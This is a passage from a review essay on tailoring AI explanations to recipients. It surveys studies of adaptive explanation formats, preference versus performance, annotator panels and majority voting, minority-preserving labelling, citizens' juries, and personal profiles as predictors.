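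The program also needs feedback fairly soon on whether each decision was right. In Quizbowl, the answer comes at the end of the question, but a bank may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays, and it never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid.

The ranking changed during the tournament. At first the program favoured the list of alternative guesses, which Feng and Boyd-Graber think may be the easiest explanation to understand. Later it ranked highlights on the question first, similar questions second and the alternative guesses third. Part of the change may have come from the program gathering more data. But if players also needed different help once they had some practice, a system that asked them only once, at the start, would have recorded only their needs as beginners.

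### What people like and what helps them

LinUCB used improvements in players' scores as its reward and took no account of what players liked. This distinction matters because people may not like the explanations that help them most, as Buçinca and colleagues found in an experiment on judging the fat content of food. Similarly, Tintarev and Masthoff reported in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Explanations for Recommender Systems* (2012) that tailoring explanations to a person's interests could increase satisfaction while making decisions worse.

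In *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability*, Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2024) studied the conflict in a driving simulator. In their first experiment, 30 people guided a self-driving car through a city laid out as a seven-by-seven grid. At each junction, an assistant recommended a turn and explained it with a sentence, a highlighted image or a decision tree (a flowchart of true-or-false checks). About 30% of the recommendations were wrong, and their explanations relied on something irrelevant, such as the weather or the radio. The researchers had told participants to do the opposite of the recommendation when they saw such an explanation.

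Participants liked the sentences best, and they accepted fewer wrong recommendations with sentences than with images. Preference was therefore a fairly good guide to performance for the group, but it was less useful for individuals, because people who favoured a form did not perform significantly better with it. The decision trees were the least popular and took the longest to read, yet people made fewer mistakes in a row with them than with sentences or images.

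In a second experiment, with 60 people, the program chose the form of each explanation. After every junction, participants said whether they wanted to see more explanations of that form. One strategy followed these answers and showed a form less often the more "no" answers it had received. Another did the same with wrong turns. A balanced strategy mixed the two, choosing each form with probability

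λ · p(preference) + (1 − λ) · p(performance),

where the two probabilities are the ones that the separate strategies would have used. A neural network predicted which way the person would turn, and λ was high when it expected a correct turn. The program therefore went along with people's wishes when a mistake seemed unlikely, and otherwise showed them what had worked for them before.

Each participant used the balanced strategy for three drives and one alternative for another three. The strategy based only on preferences received more "yes" answers than the balanced one (p = 0.02), but people using it accepted more wrong recommendations (p = 0.02) and took more unnecessary steps (p = 0.04). After the drives, participants did not rate the preference-only strategy higher for accommodating their preferences, and the ratings slightly favored the balanced strategy, though not significantly (p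 = 0.12). People's opinions can therefore depend on when a designer asks for them.

Only 12 people took part in the comparison between these two strategies, so its results are tentative. Silva and colleagues estimated they would have needed more than 60 to settle the question about ratings. The balanced strategy also always had access to the correct turn, an advantage few real systems have. Some of the over-reliance had little to do with the explanations. Participants sometimes recognized a recommendation as wrong but followed it anyway, because it pointed towards their destination and they hoped the road would be clear.

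In a larger, more recent experiment, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025, *Beyond Satisfaction*) asked 189 people to choose the age at which imaginary Americans should start claiming Social Security, the public pension, to receive the most money overall. All participants saw the correct answer after each of ten practice cases. One third saw only that. Another third also read a useful explanation, for example that someone who will live a long time should claim later to get higher monthly payments. The rest also read an empty one, for example that claiming at 70 brings this person the most in the long run. Everyone then did ten new cases without help.

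| Explanation during practice | Average error in the test, in years |
|---|---|
| None | 2.87 |
| Empty | 3.05 |
| Useful | 2.52 |

People who had read useful explanations made significantly smaller errors than those who had read empty ones. Their errors were also smaller than those of people given no explanations, though not significantly (p = 0.07), and they earned significantly larger accuracy bonuses than that group (p = 0.04). Yet satisfaction with the AI was the same for useful and empty explanations, to within half a point on a seven-point scale, so a designer relying on those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the useful ones.

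Each participant saw only one kind of explanation, so the experiment does not show that people would choose the empty kind if they could compare the two. Participants did have some sense of how well they were doing, since those who made smaller errors were more likely to say that the practice had prepared them well (a correlation of −0.39 between error and rating). But participants' satisfaction with the AI was almost unrelated to their errors (−0.07). *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) similarly reports, from earlier research, that the effects of explanations on people's perceptions can differ from, or even oppose, their effects on performance.

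This conflict is a stronger reason to doubt some kinds of input than others. Someone who says "I'd like more explanations of this sort" is guessing about what helps them and may be wrong, whereas marking "annoying" as relevant to a film review draws on knowledge of film reviews, which most people have. Recipients may be better at judging what matters to the task than at judging which display will improve their decisions, so a designer has good reason to ask them what matters and to test the displays.

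### Reasons that fit what people already believe

Even answers about relevance can reflect what people expected to hear. Ahn, Alikhani and colleagues (2025), in *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, surveyed 698 people about explanations for imagined AI decisions, such as a refused loan or a film recommendation. Explaining their preferences in their own words, 135 participants (19%) mentioned particular features they considered important or unnecessary. In the loan scenario they often named employment and annual income, and one person wrote, "income matters." Such comments were less common in the medical scenarios, where people may not have known what to expect.

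Ahn and colleagues take this as a sign that people favour explanations that fit their prior knowledge or beliefs. The evidence is indirect, because the survey did not record what people believed beforehand, and someone who thinks income matters to a lender is usually right. The figure of 135 counts only those who volunteered such a reason, so it does not measure how common the tendency is.

In the same survey's film and loan scenarios, 32 participants objected to explanations that mentioned demographic details such as age, gender or marital status, which they considered useless or irrelevant. Some were concerned about privacy or profiling. But if a lender's model did count an applicant's age against them, letting the applicant remove age from the explanation would also remove the evidence they needed to challenge the decision.

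People's view of the AI's verdict can also affect their answers. According to *When more precision is worse* (2026), ratings of an AI's performance depend strongly on whether people agree with its decision. A recipient who calls an explanation poor may therefore be objecting to the verdict. A designer could ask which features matter before showing the verdict, but people would then have to think of the features themselves, which the open-ended group in Study 1 did not do very well.

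Ahn and colleagues suggest letting people question individual parts of an explanation, for example by clicking on a feature to ask why it is important. This would give someone with a mistaken belief a chance to discover it before the system adapts to it. They also recommend that a system that infers people's preferences explain how it did so and let them correct mistakes. They did not test either idea. Both would add to the recipient's workload, and people who are confident in a mistaken belief may be the least likely to question the explanation.

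### Unequal time and skill

Lai and colleagues warn that if explanations depend on each recipient's input, people with more time or expertise will get better ones. They did not test this directly, for instance by comparing hurried participants with careful ones, but Study 1 gives some indication of how it could happen. The open-ended and critique groups came from the same pool of people, yet the difference in format alone was enough for the open-ended group to give much poorer input and get noticeably worse explanations. A recipient who rushes through the questions could likewise give poor input and get a worse explanation. Critiquing highlights is easier, but the income experiment by Ghai and colleagues suggests that people who know little about the task may endorse the model's mistakes.

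A system that learns from recipients' behaviour doesn't have to ask them questions, but it may favour people who use it often. In the Quizbowl experiments, the experts played more than twice as many questions as the crowdworkers and gained more from the adaptive display. They also knew far more trivia and were playing against each other, so the extra questions may not explain the larger gain. Still, a program that needs about 60 decisions to settle on a ranking is of little use to someone who applies for a loan once in ten years.

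Better questions could narrow the gap. Lai and colleagues recommend more efficient ways of eliciting input, and suggest that better prompts and incentives could improve open-ended answers. For example, a prompt might ask separately for words that signal a bad film, which the open-ended group had neglected. For people who cannot spare even a few minutes, a designer can use a panel's answers instead. That should reduce the inequality, but it also removes the control that seems to have made recipients find the AI more useful.

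## Asking a panel of similar people

In Study 2, Lai and colleagues tested explanations based on the majority vote of Study 1's critique group, a panel of roughly 40 people. They used the whole group to avoid arbitrary decisions about whom to leave out, but expected a much smaller panel to be enough.

Another 161 people, who gave no input, then judged 20 reviews each. The AI was again wrong about half of the reviews. These people came from the same website as the panel and met the same conditions, such as living in the United States and speaking English as a first language. Two of the four groups judged the fixed set of 20 reviews from Study 1, and the other two judged reviews drawn at random. In each pair, one group saw LIME's original explanations and the other saw the panel's selective ones.

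With random reviews, the panel's explanations made a clear difference:

| Random reviews | Original explanations | Panel's selective explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 74.6% | 81.8% |
| Agreement with the AI | 69.0% | 63.3% |
| Over-reliance | 44.4% | 31.5% |
| Highlights pointing to the right answer when the AI was wrong | 35.9% | 43.5% |
| Highlights pointing to the right answer when the AI was right | 77.7% | 79.2% |

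The differences in accuracy, agreement and over-reliance were all significant (p < 0.05). Because the AI was right about half the time, these figures imply that people accepted its right answers 93.6% of the time with the original explanations and 95.1% with the selective ones. Nearly all the gain in accuracy therefore came from people rejecting more wrong answers, which explanations in other experiments have often failed to help them do.

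The gain would be smaller in ordinary use. If people accepted and rejected advice at the same rates but the AI was right 85.2% of the time, as it was on the full set of test reviews, their accuracy would rise from about 88% to 91%. Even this gain assumes people would check an AI that is usually right as carefully as one that is wrong half the time.

Greying out words removed some of the AI's bad reasons, but when the AI was wrong, most of the remaining highlights still supported the wrong answer. Many of the words that the critique group's own models greyed out most often in Study 1 were ones like "this", "is" and "and", which a standard list of function words would also include. Study 2 had no group that saw explanations with only the words on such a list greyed out, so we don't know how much the panel's judgement contributed. It also had no group that worked without the AI.

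People who saw the panel's explanations felt they understood the AI better, whether the reviews were random or fixed. They didn't find the AI more useful or the task less demanding, and they took about as long as the people who saw the original explanations. With the fixed reviews, accuracy and over-reliance didn't change significantly, and accuracy was, if anything, slightly worse.

### Comparing the panel with the recipient

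Taken together, the two studies might seem to show that a panel's input improves decisions and a recipient's own input does not. But Lai and colleagues never tested recipients' own input on random reviews:

| Source of input | Fixed reviews | Random reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient | No significant change in accuracy or over-reliance | Not tested |
| Panel | No significant change in accuracy or over-reliance | Accuracy up 7.2 points, over-reliance down 12.9 points |

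Neither the recipients' own input nor the panel's helped significantly on the fixed reviews, the only ones that allow a comparison. On random reviews, recipients' own input might have done better than the panel's because it reflects how each person judges a review. It might also have done worse, because it includes all of a person's careless clicks, many of which a majority vote would filter out.

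The benefits of personal control are also uncertain. Ratings of the AI's usefulness rose significantly in Study 1 but not in Study 2. This does not establish that the effects differ, and the researchers did not report a direct test of the difference. The studies also recruited separate groups of people, who were paid an average of $10 an hour in Study 1 and $12 in Study 2.

If the difference is real, it could be due to control, extra practice, or the explanations themselves, since people who gave input saw explanations that followed their own answers. Lai and colleagues credited practice with making these people slightly faster.

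The saving in effort is easier to establish. If each person judges about 100 words, a panel of 40 gives about 4,000 answers, as many as 40 recipients answering for themselves. The panel saves work once there are more than 40 recipients, and a panel of ten would save work once there are more than ten. A designer with thousands of users therefore has a strong reason to use a panel, even if its explanations are somewhat worse than personal ones.

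### What a majority vote does

A majority vote works well when the question has a right answer and most people tend to find it. Suppose five annotators each have a 70% chance of judging a word correctly, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right if three, four or all five of them are right, which has a probability of

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.84.

With eleven such annotators, the figure is 92%. The Marquis de Condorcet published this result in 1785, and it helps explain why simple voting is so hard to beat. *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (2026) describes a research protocol that pools labels from language models by simple voting. According to the paper, the protocol uses voting partly because earlier annotation studies found that it outperformed more complex statistical methods with 10 to 20 fairly reliable annotators.

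The same arithmetic applies in reverse when panel members share a bad habit, such as rejecting "annoying" in a favourable review. If only 40% of people accept such a word as relevant, a panel of five will accept it 32% of the time and a panel of eleven only 25% of the time. Because adding members makes the mistake more likely, the remedy is to ask them a better question.

Other disagreements are matters of taste rather than mistakes. Suppose 4 of 10 panel members find a word relevant. A majority vote records it as irrelevant, and a system that follows the vote greys it out for everyone, including the 40% of recipients who would want to see it. A larger panel would make this outcome more certain. In the film-review system, the vote alone doesn't decide whether the word is greyed out, because the belief prediction model also uses the word's similarity to words the majority endorsed, but the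 four dissenting votes still have no effect.

Vote counts also don't show whether the same people keep losing. Suppose an explanation highlights ten words and the panel splits 60 to 40 on each. If people dissent independently on each word, the average recipient disagrees with the panel about four words, and only about one in 165 agrees with it about all ten. The counts would be identical if the same 40% always dissented, but then six recipients in ten would get exactly the explanation they want and the other four would disagree with every choice in it.

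Some evidence suggests that people from different social groups tend to disagree. Thorn Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard (2023), in *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?*, analysed the answers of 744 people from six groups, defined by age (under 36 or over 37) and ethnicity (Black, Latino or White). Each person labelled about ten short texts and marked the words that supported the label. The texts came from three collections, two of which concerned sentiment, and one of those two consisted of sentences from film reviews. To separate disagreement about reasons from disagreement about answers, the researchers compared only texts that all six groups had given the same label.

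They measured the overlap between two people's marked words as

2 × (words both marked) / (words A marked + words B marked),

which is 1 if they marked the same words and 0 if they had none in common. White annotators' choices were on average the most similar to everyone else's. Young Black annotators' choices overlapped least with those of other groups, especially on the sentiment tasks. *Fine-Grained Perspectives* (2026) similarly reports that people can give the same label for different reasons, though from only a few annotators.

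However, each text had only one annotator from each group, so some apparent group differences may be differences between individuals. The comparison cannot show, for example, whether two young Black annotators would have agreed with each other more than with an older White one.

Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues also compared people's choices with explanations of 16 language models. On the sentiment tasks, the explanations mostly matched older people's choices better than younger people's, but on film reviews they matched young White annotators' choices better than those of older White annotators. The gap between the best- and worst-matched groups averaged 0.054, while the average overlap was 0.29. The explanations therefore matched every group rather poorly, and some slightly worse than others, before any panel had influenced them. A panel drawn mainly from the better-matched groups could widen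 the gap.

### Keeping minority views visible

The simplest alternative to a majority vote is to record the proportion of people who gave each answer. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) distinguishes hard labels, which record only the winning answer, from soft labels, which can record how opinion was split. A word that 4 of 10 people find relevant gets a hard label of 0 but a soft label of 0.4. A belief prediction model could learn from these proportions, and the display could shade each word to show recipients how much the panel disagreed about it. According to the paper, soft labels have made models more accurate in several settings. However, a soft label doesn't record who disagreed, and a display with many shades of grey may be harder to read than one with two.

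Pooling judgements loses more information when people have to choose one whole explanation from several. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) compared ways of pooling people's judgements of three AI responses, A, B and C. When only the winner of each contest counted, A looked clearly dominant. But at least two-thirds of people found A acceptable for 79 prompts, B for 80 and C for 73, so most of A's apparent dominance came from the counting rule. A designer will learn more by asking a panel "which of these explanations would you accept?" than by asking "which is best?", and may find that offering recipients a choice has little downside.

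*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) proposes another approach, based on rule-based models of how annotators decide that a text is unsafe. The researchers fitted one model to the majority's labels and others to the labels of particular groups, then looked for rules that appeared only in a group's model. They propose adding the rules of under-represented groups to the majority's model. Since a rule can only make the model more likely to call a text unsafe, one group's rules can't cancel another's. An equivalent explanation would highlight a word if either the majority or a sizeable minority group found it relevant. This would keep some words that a majority vote would remove, but it would also make explanations longer, which partly defeats the purpose of selection.

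These additions require the designer to know which groups matter. Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, instead formed groups from the answers alone. Their program calculated how well each pair of annotators agreed on the texts both had labelled, then grouped people with similar patterns of answers. In a collection of Nigerian Pidgin posts, for example, it sorted eleven annotators into three groups. It took a majority vote within each group and trained a model to predict each group's answers separately.

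They tested the approach on sentiment, emotion and hate speech in 18 languages. With their best-performing kind of model, it scored an average of 11.4 points higher than a majority vote for sentiment, 4.1 for emotion and 12.7 for hate speech, on a 0-to-100 scale that gives each label equal weight. These margins probably overstate the benefit. On the Nigerian Pidgin and Mozambican Portuguese sentiment data, the majority-vote models scored 23.5 and 26.5, almost exactly what a model would get by giving every post the most common label, so they seem to have learned nothing. Many of the 40 datasets also had too few annotators to group, so the program treated each annotator as a group.

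The choice of test is a bigger problem for keeping minorities visible. Belay and colleagues combined the groups' predictions by majority vote and scored the result against the majority's labels, so their results are evidence that grouping can help predict the majority view, but not that it serves anyone outside the majority. A designer of explanations could skip the final vote and keep a separate explanation model for each group. Recipients would then have to answer a few questions to be assigned to a group, which is more work than they normally do when a panel is used, but much less than judging 100 words.

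*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) makes the choice of voters explicit. Its system classifies online comments as toxic or non-toxic, a question on which annotators often disagree. The designer specifies the makeup of a twelve-seat jury, for example six women and six men, or four Black jurors. The system randomly draws matching annotators from its training data, predicts how each would rate a new comment, and averages the predictions. It repeats this for 100 juries of the same composition and takes the median verdict. It also shows how each simulated juror voted and can search for the smallest change in the jury that would reverse the decision.

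On a scale from 0 to 4, an ordinary model trained on pooled labels predicted individual annotators' ratings with an average error of 0.90, compared with 0.61 for Gordon and colleagues' jury learning system. The ordinary model's error was 1.12 for Black annotators and 0.83 for Asian annotators. Jury learning reduced these errors to 0.65 and 0.62, which removed most of the difference between the groups.

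The researchers then asked moderators of online communities to compose juries, and analysed 16 of them. The original annotators were 74% White, while the moderators' juries had 2.9 times as many non-White members. These juries reversed an average of 13.6% of the ordinary model's decisions, and the original annotators had disagreed more about the reversed comments than about the others. These figures show that a jury's composition affects the outcome, but not that the new decisions were better, because there is no agreed right answer about which comments are toxic.

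A jury of this kind could vote on whether a word belongs in an explanation, but a lack of data is an obstacle. Gordon and colleagues' test set alone included more than 11,000 annotators, with information about their race, gender and politics, while the film-review panel had about 40 members. Each jury also still combines its members' ratings into one verdict, so a lone dissenter has little influence, although the designer now has to decide openly who votes.

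### Choosing the panel

A panel needs more people when the population it represents is more divided. If 90% of the population finds a word relevant, a majority of five randomly chosen people will agree with them 99% of the time. If only 60% does, a panel of 11 will get the population's majority view wrong about a quarter of the time, and a panel of 41 about a tenth of the time. A designer could therefore start with a small panel and ask more people only about the words its members disagree on.

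Applying a panel's answers to new cases is also difficult, even when several people rate each case. *Knowing What You Cannot Explain* (2025) describes a model trained on ratings of explanations for 1,050 predictions, with five raters for each. The model scored 0.64 at distinguishing poorly rated explanations from the rest, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It did better than the alternatives, but it still failed to predict much of the raters' judgement.

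Enlarging a panel does not correct a skewed selection of annotators. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on data annotation, argues that majority voting typically favours a Western, White and male perspective because such annotators are so numerous. Balancing a panel by age, gender and ethnicity helps, but it may capture only a small part of the variation in people's judgements. When Gordon and colleagues gave their model information about annotators' groups, its average error fell by 0.09 to 0.81. Identifying the individual annotators reduced it by another 0.20. Toxicity is probably more contested than film reviews, so the proportions may differ for other tasks, but a demographically balanced panel can still misrepresent many of the people in each group.

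Recruiting similar people is also difficult because their recorded demographics may not match how they describe themselves. Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues used Prolific's records to find people of the right age and ethnicity, then asked participants to describe themselves. Many answers did not match the records, and in particular, many people recruited as Latino identified themselves as White. The researchers noted that these were not necessarily errors, since people can belong to more than one group, but they excluded and replaced these participants. They also removed people who gave a different age or failed an attention check, which left 744 of 929 annotators in the analysis. The exclusions made the groups easier to compare but left out people who don't fit neatly into one group.

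Pay probably affects who takes part too. Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues paid about £7.10 an hour, and the film-review panel earned about $10. Rates like these may attract people with time to spare and deter busy people, yet a panel is supposed to stand in for people who are too busy to do the work. Who counts as similar also depends on the task. Prolific participants may represent readers of film reviews well, but a panel for rejected loan applicants would ideally include people a lender has turned down, who are harder to find.

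The developer usually recruits the panel, pays it and writes its questions, so it can choose people who will give convenient answers. Suppose a lender's model relies heavily on postcode. A panel of contented customers might well call postcode irrelevant to a loan, and a selective explanation would then grey out the factor that a rejected applicant might want to challenge. The lender could truthfully say that it had followed human input. Lai and colleagues asked how to stop developers from deliberately misrepresenting recipients, but did not propose an answer.

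Gordon and colleagues suggest that organizations publish the composition of their juries and let outsiders try different ones. They compare this with an American legal procedure that lets a party object when the other side removes jurors on improper grounds. They also warn that a company could use a jury to avoid blame for decisions that remain its own. The questions put to a panel should be public too, because a skewed question can do as much damage as a skewed panel. *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (2026) measures how well explanations match the words that people in each group marked, and calculates the gap between the best- and worst-served groups. An auditor could apply such a measure to a panel's explanations and might find a poor fit even if the panel looked balanced, provided that the auditor collected fresh answers from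 people outside the panel.

### Panels that deliberate first

Annotators normally answer alone, after a few lines of instructions. A citizens' jury is a group of ordinary people, chosen to resemble the population, who hear evidence and discuss it for several days before they answer. In February 2019, two such juries met in England to consider explanations of AI decisions. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, co-commissioned them while working with The Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, on guidance for organizations. ICO and The Alan Turing Institute's *Project explAIn Interim report* (2019) says they did not rely on surveys or focus groups because the subject was too complex for people to judge without time to learn about it.

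van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021), in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, describe the selection. From 451 applicants, the organizers chose 18 people in Manchester and 18 in Coventry. They matched them to the census on age, gender, ethnicity, education and employment, and to a national survey on how comfortable people were with automated decisions. They rejected anyone with special knowledge of the subject or an interest in the outcome. Jurors received £500 for the five days and £25 for expenses, or £18,900 for all 36. Three independent overseers checked the materials for bias.

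The jurors heard expert witnesses, including one who argued for accuracy and one for explanations. They then chose between three imaginary systems in each of four situations. System A was 75% accurate and could explain its decisions fully. System B was 85% accurate and could identify which factors mattered but not how they affected the result. System C was 95% accurate and gave no explanation.

| Decision | Votes for A | Votes for B | Votes for C |
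|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing a stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching a kidney to a patient | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Shortlisting job applicants | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Choosing offenders for rehabilitation instead of prosecution | 15 | 13 | 8 |

The jurors often based their reasons on what a person could do with an explanation. In the medical cases, they thought that accuracy saved lives and that patients could not change the relevant facts anyway. One juror compared a kidney match to winning the lottery, where nobody needs to know the order in which the balls came out. For job applications, where people had something to change, the jurors wanted feedback that would help them improve. In the criminal case, they wanted transparency and a chance to detect bias. In effect, they were choosing between different goals for an explanation.

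The two juries had the same facilitators, materials and witnesses, but they did not always agree. On job applications, the Manchester jury split its votes equally between the three systems, while 14 of the 18 Coventry jurors chose B. Small panels can give different answers even after careful selection and five days of discussion.

The set-up may also have influenced the votes. The medical witnesses included a kidney patient and a support worker from a stroke charity, whereas the witnesses on jobs and crime spoke for the system's users, not for the people its decisions would affect. When the ICO and the Turing Institute presented the results to people from industry, some doubted that jurors would have given up explanations so readily if they had imagined themselves receiving a wrong diagnosis. Many specialists also reject the idea that accuracy and explanation must conflict. The two organisations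 acknowledged this but kept the conflict to force a clear choice.

Deliberation may not have been necessary for the broad result. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* describes a survey that gave people short definitions and asked them to balance accuracy against explainability with a slider. They too put accuracy first. The juries added their reasons and the contrast between medicine and other fields. Van der Veer and colleagues concluded that a single rule entitling everyone to an explanation might not match what citizens want. The juries' findings informed the ICO and The Alan Turing Institute's *Explaining decisions made with AI*, which the ICO placed under review after a new data law took effect in June 2025.

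Five days of evidence also make jurors less like the people they represent. The Jefferson Center, which helped run the juries, quotes a Coventry juror who felt "like quite an expert" by the end. A rejected job applicant has not had that preparation, so they may want something from an explanation that a juror considers unnecessary, or fail to understand what a juror finds clear.

The organizers did not ask the jurors what an explanation should contain, how it should look or when people should receive it. A designer could use a citizens' jury to decide what explanations are for, then ask a panel of annotators similar to the recipients to mark the reasons that serve that purpose.

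## Testing whether preferences are shared

A panel can stand in for recipients only if the shared-preference assumption holds, at least roughly. The film-review experiments could not test this assumption because no participant saw both explanations based on their own answers and explanations based on the panel's. Munduku and Negre (2026) made that comparison in *Learning from How Users Interpret* and added a third explanation based on a stranger's answers.

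Their explanations accompanied recommendations for events such as a concert. Each had six sentences covering the price, the journey, what the event offered, what attending it would be like, when it took place and what conditions applied. Everyone who read about the concert got the same six sentences, and only the order varied.

### Own, borrowed and averaged profiles

The researchers first asked 122 people to read about four everyday services, including a phone plan and a meal-kit delivery, and write down how they interpreted what they read. Each service came with six pieces of information of the same kinds as in the later explanations. Participants did not have to rank the pieces or say which ones mattered.

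A program then estimated how prominent each piece was in each text. It compared the meaning of every sentence the person had written with the meaning of every piece, and kept the highest similarity s for each piece. If s reached 0.46, the program counted the piece as used and gave it the weight

weight of piece i = s(i) / Σ s(j),

where the sum runs over all the pieces the person had used. Unused pieces got a weight of zero. The program combined each person's weights from the four texts and sorted the six kinds of information from highest to lowest. A final step put the two kinds that the person most often mentioned together next to each other, but it changed only 28 of the 122 orders. A profile was therefore little more than a ranking of six kinds of information.

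In a later session, the same people read recommendations for a film, an exhibition, a cooking workshop and a concert. The sentence order in one explanation followed the person's own profile, in another it followed a different participant's profile, and in a third it followed the average profile of the other 121 people. In the fourth, a small language model set the order using the person's profile, the recommendation and the six sentences. The researchers rotated the orders so that each appeared about equally often with each event. The text disappeared when a participant finished reading, and the participant then answered two multiple-choice questions, one about a single fact and one that required combining at least two facts.

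| Order based on | Right answers (of 244) | Single fact | Combined facts | Said they understood | Would accept the recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own profile | 211 (86.5%) | 89.3% | 83.6% | 63.1% | 39.3% |
| Another person's profile | 161 (66.0%) | 72.1% | 59.8% | 32.8% | 41.0% |
| Average profile | 156 (63.9%) | 68.9% | 59.0% | 34.4% | 45.9% |
| Language model with own profile | 178 (73.0%) | 81.1% | 64.8% | 44.3% | 45.9% |

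After adjustment for question difficulty and differences between people, the odds of a right answer with people's own profiles were 3.8 times the odds with a stranger's profile, 4.2 times those with the average profile and 2.7 times those with the language model's order (p < 0.001 for each). Fewer people said their own order took a lot of mental effort (23.0%, against 36.1% for each of the others), but this difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests. The order also did not significantly change how many people accepted the recommendation.

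The average profile did no better than a stranger's. The gap was only five answers, and a rough calculation from the totals puts the average profile between about 10 points worse and 6 points better. Even so, the result is disappointing for supporters of panels. An average can suit nobody. For example, if half the readers want the price first and half want it last, the average puts it in the middle. The experiment had no group that read the sentences in random order or in an order chosen by a writer, so we don't know whether the average profile helped at all.

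A gain of 20 points from sentence order alone is surprisingly large, and other researchers should try to repeat it. The participants were unpaid volunteers recruited from lecture halls, social media and a group of doctoral students. Each profile was based on four texts, or about 18 sentences, and nobody compared the program's analysis of these texts with a human's. Participants answered from memory, so the order may have helped them remember the sentences as well as understand them. The questions were about the event, not why the system had recommended it, so they did not test understanding of an AI model.

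People's own profiles did not always work better. For the concert, 78.3% of answers were right with the language model's order and 73.4% with people's own. Each figure is based on about 60 answers, so chance could easily explain the difference, and Munduku and Negre offered no other explanation.

A larger gap in the design is that nobody saw an order based on preferences they had stated. Asking people what they would like to read first might have worked as well as analysing four texts, or it might have worked worse. *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026) compared the preferences people stated about AI help with email to those their choices revealed. The correlation was only 0.11 among people who were comfortable with AI and −0.55 among those who were uncomfortable with it, so the second group's stated preferences tended to be the opposite of what they chose.

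### Personal characteristics as predictors

Four texts are a lot of work for someone who wants to know about a concert. Recipients could avoid it if their age, gender or personality predicted what they needed. Nimmo, Constantinides and colleagues (2024), in *User Characteristics in Explainable AI*, examined how much such characteristics matter. They gave 149 people 20 minutes to check online comments that an AI had classified as toxic or non-toxic. The ten words that LIME ranked as most important were highlighted in each comment, and participants could correct the AI's labels and the weights of the words. Afterwards, they rated their trust in the system and their understanding of it, and took a 15-point test on how it worked.

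Age, gender, experience with AI and five personality traits barely predicted people's trust, their felt understanding or how actively they used the system. Older people did slightly worse on the test, by about 1.1 points per 20 years of age, and so did people who scored higher on openness to new ideas. Together, age and personality accounted for 11% of the variation in test scores. Nimmo and colleagues suggested that lay users may be more alike than different, and that designers should concentrate on larger groups, such as data scientists, domain experts and regulators.

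The first of these suggestions goes further than the results support. Judging from the regression figures, test scores had a standard deviation of about 2.7 points, so people differed considerably in how well they understood the system, but the measured characteristics didn't explain most of the difference. Everyone also saw the same type of explanation, so two participants with the same score might still need different ones. The study could detect who understood this type better, but not whether some people would have done better with another.

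Nimmo and colleagues acknowledged that their ten-item personality test measures openness poorly, although openness was one of only two characteristics that mattered. Khadar, Timma and colleagues (2025), in *Explain it Like I'm Me*, returned to the question with a 44-item personality test and a short exam on AI. They also had 149 participants, who judged whether eight people from a 1994 census earned more than $50,000 a year, first alone and then with an AI's prediction and a chart of how much each feature had contributed to that prediction. The researchers had picked borderline cases, and the AI was right about four of the eight.

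Khadar and colleagues again found very little when they looked for straight-line relationships. Models that could fit curves and combinations of characteristics accounted for roughly 22 to 26% of the variation in how much people's trust changed, how much their confidence changed, and how confident they were in the AI. For example, the change in confidence rose steeply with conscientiousness, then dipped, then rose a little again. Such flexible curves can easily fit chance patterns in a sample of 149, and the researchers tried many of them, so these results need confirmation in a new sample. One of the simpler findings was that people who did better in the AI exam were less likely to follow the AI when it was wrong or ignore it when it was right.

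### Why past answers can predict more than traits

None of this contradicts Munduku and Negre, who used no information about age or personality. Two people of the same age and temperament may read quite differently, and a record of how each has read before can capture the difference. For example, four texts in which someone dwells on the price are a fairly good sign that they look for the price first, which may be hard to predict from their personality.

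In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of information directly, though for judgements of text, not explanations. They gathered about 147,000 ratings in which 2,614 people had judged how intimate, offensive, polite, safe or positive a text was. They trained a language model to predict each person's ratings. One version received the person's age, gender, race and education along with the text. Another received an arbitrary ID number instead of these details, which let it learn from that person's other ratings.

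The demographic details improved the predictions a little, and the ID numbers improved them much more. Using both was not substantially better than using the ID number alone. The small gain from demographics came mainly from people whose combination of details was unique in the data, so the details identified them just as an ID number would. Among people who shared a common combination, the gain was small and inconsistent.

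However, neither ID numbers nor demographics helped much when the model had to predict the ratings of people whose past answers it had not seen. Most participants had rated 40 to 50 texts, far more than a website visitor is likely to rate. Orlikowski and colleagues also cite a study by Fleisig and colleagues in which demographics improved the predictions and ID numbers made them worse. But the jury-learning experiments on toxic comments also found that knowing the individual annotator helped more than knowing the annotator's group.

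Khadar and colleagues reached a similar view. They blamed the conflicting results on poor measurement and proposed recording how people use explanations over time, much as a video service records what people watch. They also warned that the way a person makes decisions can change from day to day, so a system would have to keep its profile of that person up to date.

They noticed another pattern that could explain part of the disagreement. Personal characteristics tended to matter in studies where explanations taught people something, such as why a recommendation had appeared, and tended not to matter where explanations supported a decision. Munduku and Negre's experiment is of the first kind. Ordering sentences by the reader's own profile might therefore improve a loan officer's decisions less than it improved readers' memory of a concert.

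### Agreement within a situation

People may also agree about some parts of an explanation and disagree about others. In Ahn and colleagues' survey of 698 people, each participant read one of six scenarios and ranked six ways of explaining the AI's decision. One listed all the causes, and the others compared the person with somebody else, with their own past, or with a hypothetical version of themselves who would have received a different decision.

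Across all the scenarios, people ranked the complete list first on every quality they were asked about, including usefulness and trustworthiness. They found it harder to pick out the important information in it, but thought it helped them most to understand the decision. This counts against selective explanations, but the rankings record only what people valued in imagined situations. The experiments on food and pensions show that this can differ from what helps them.

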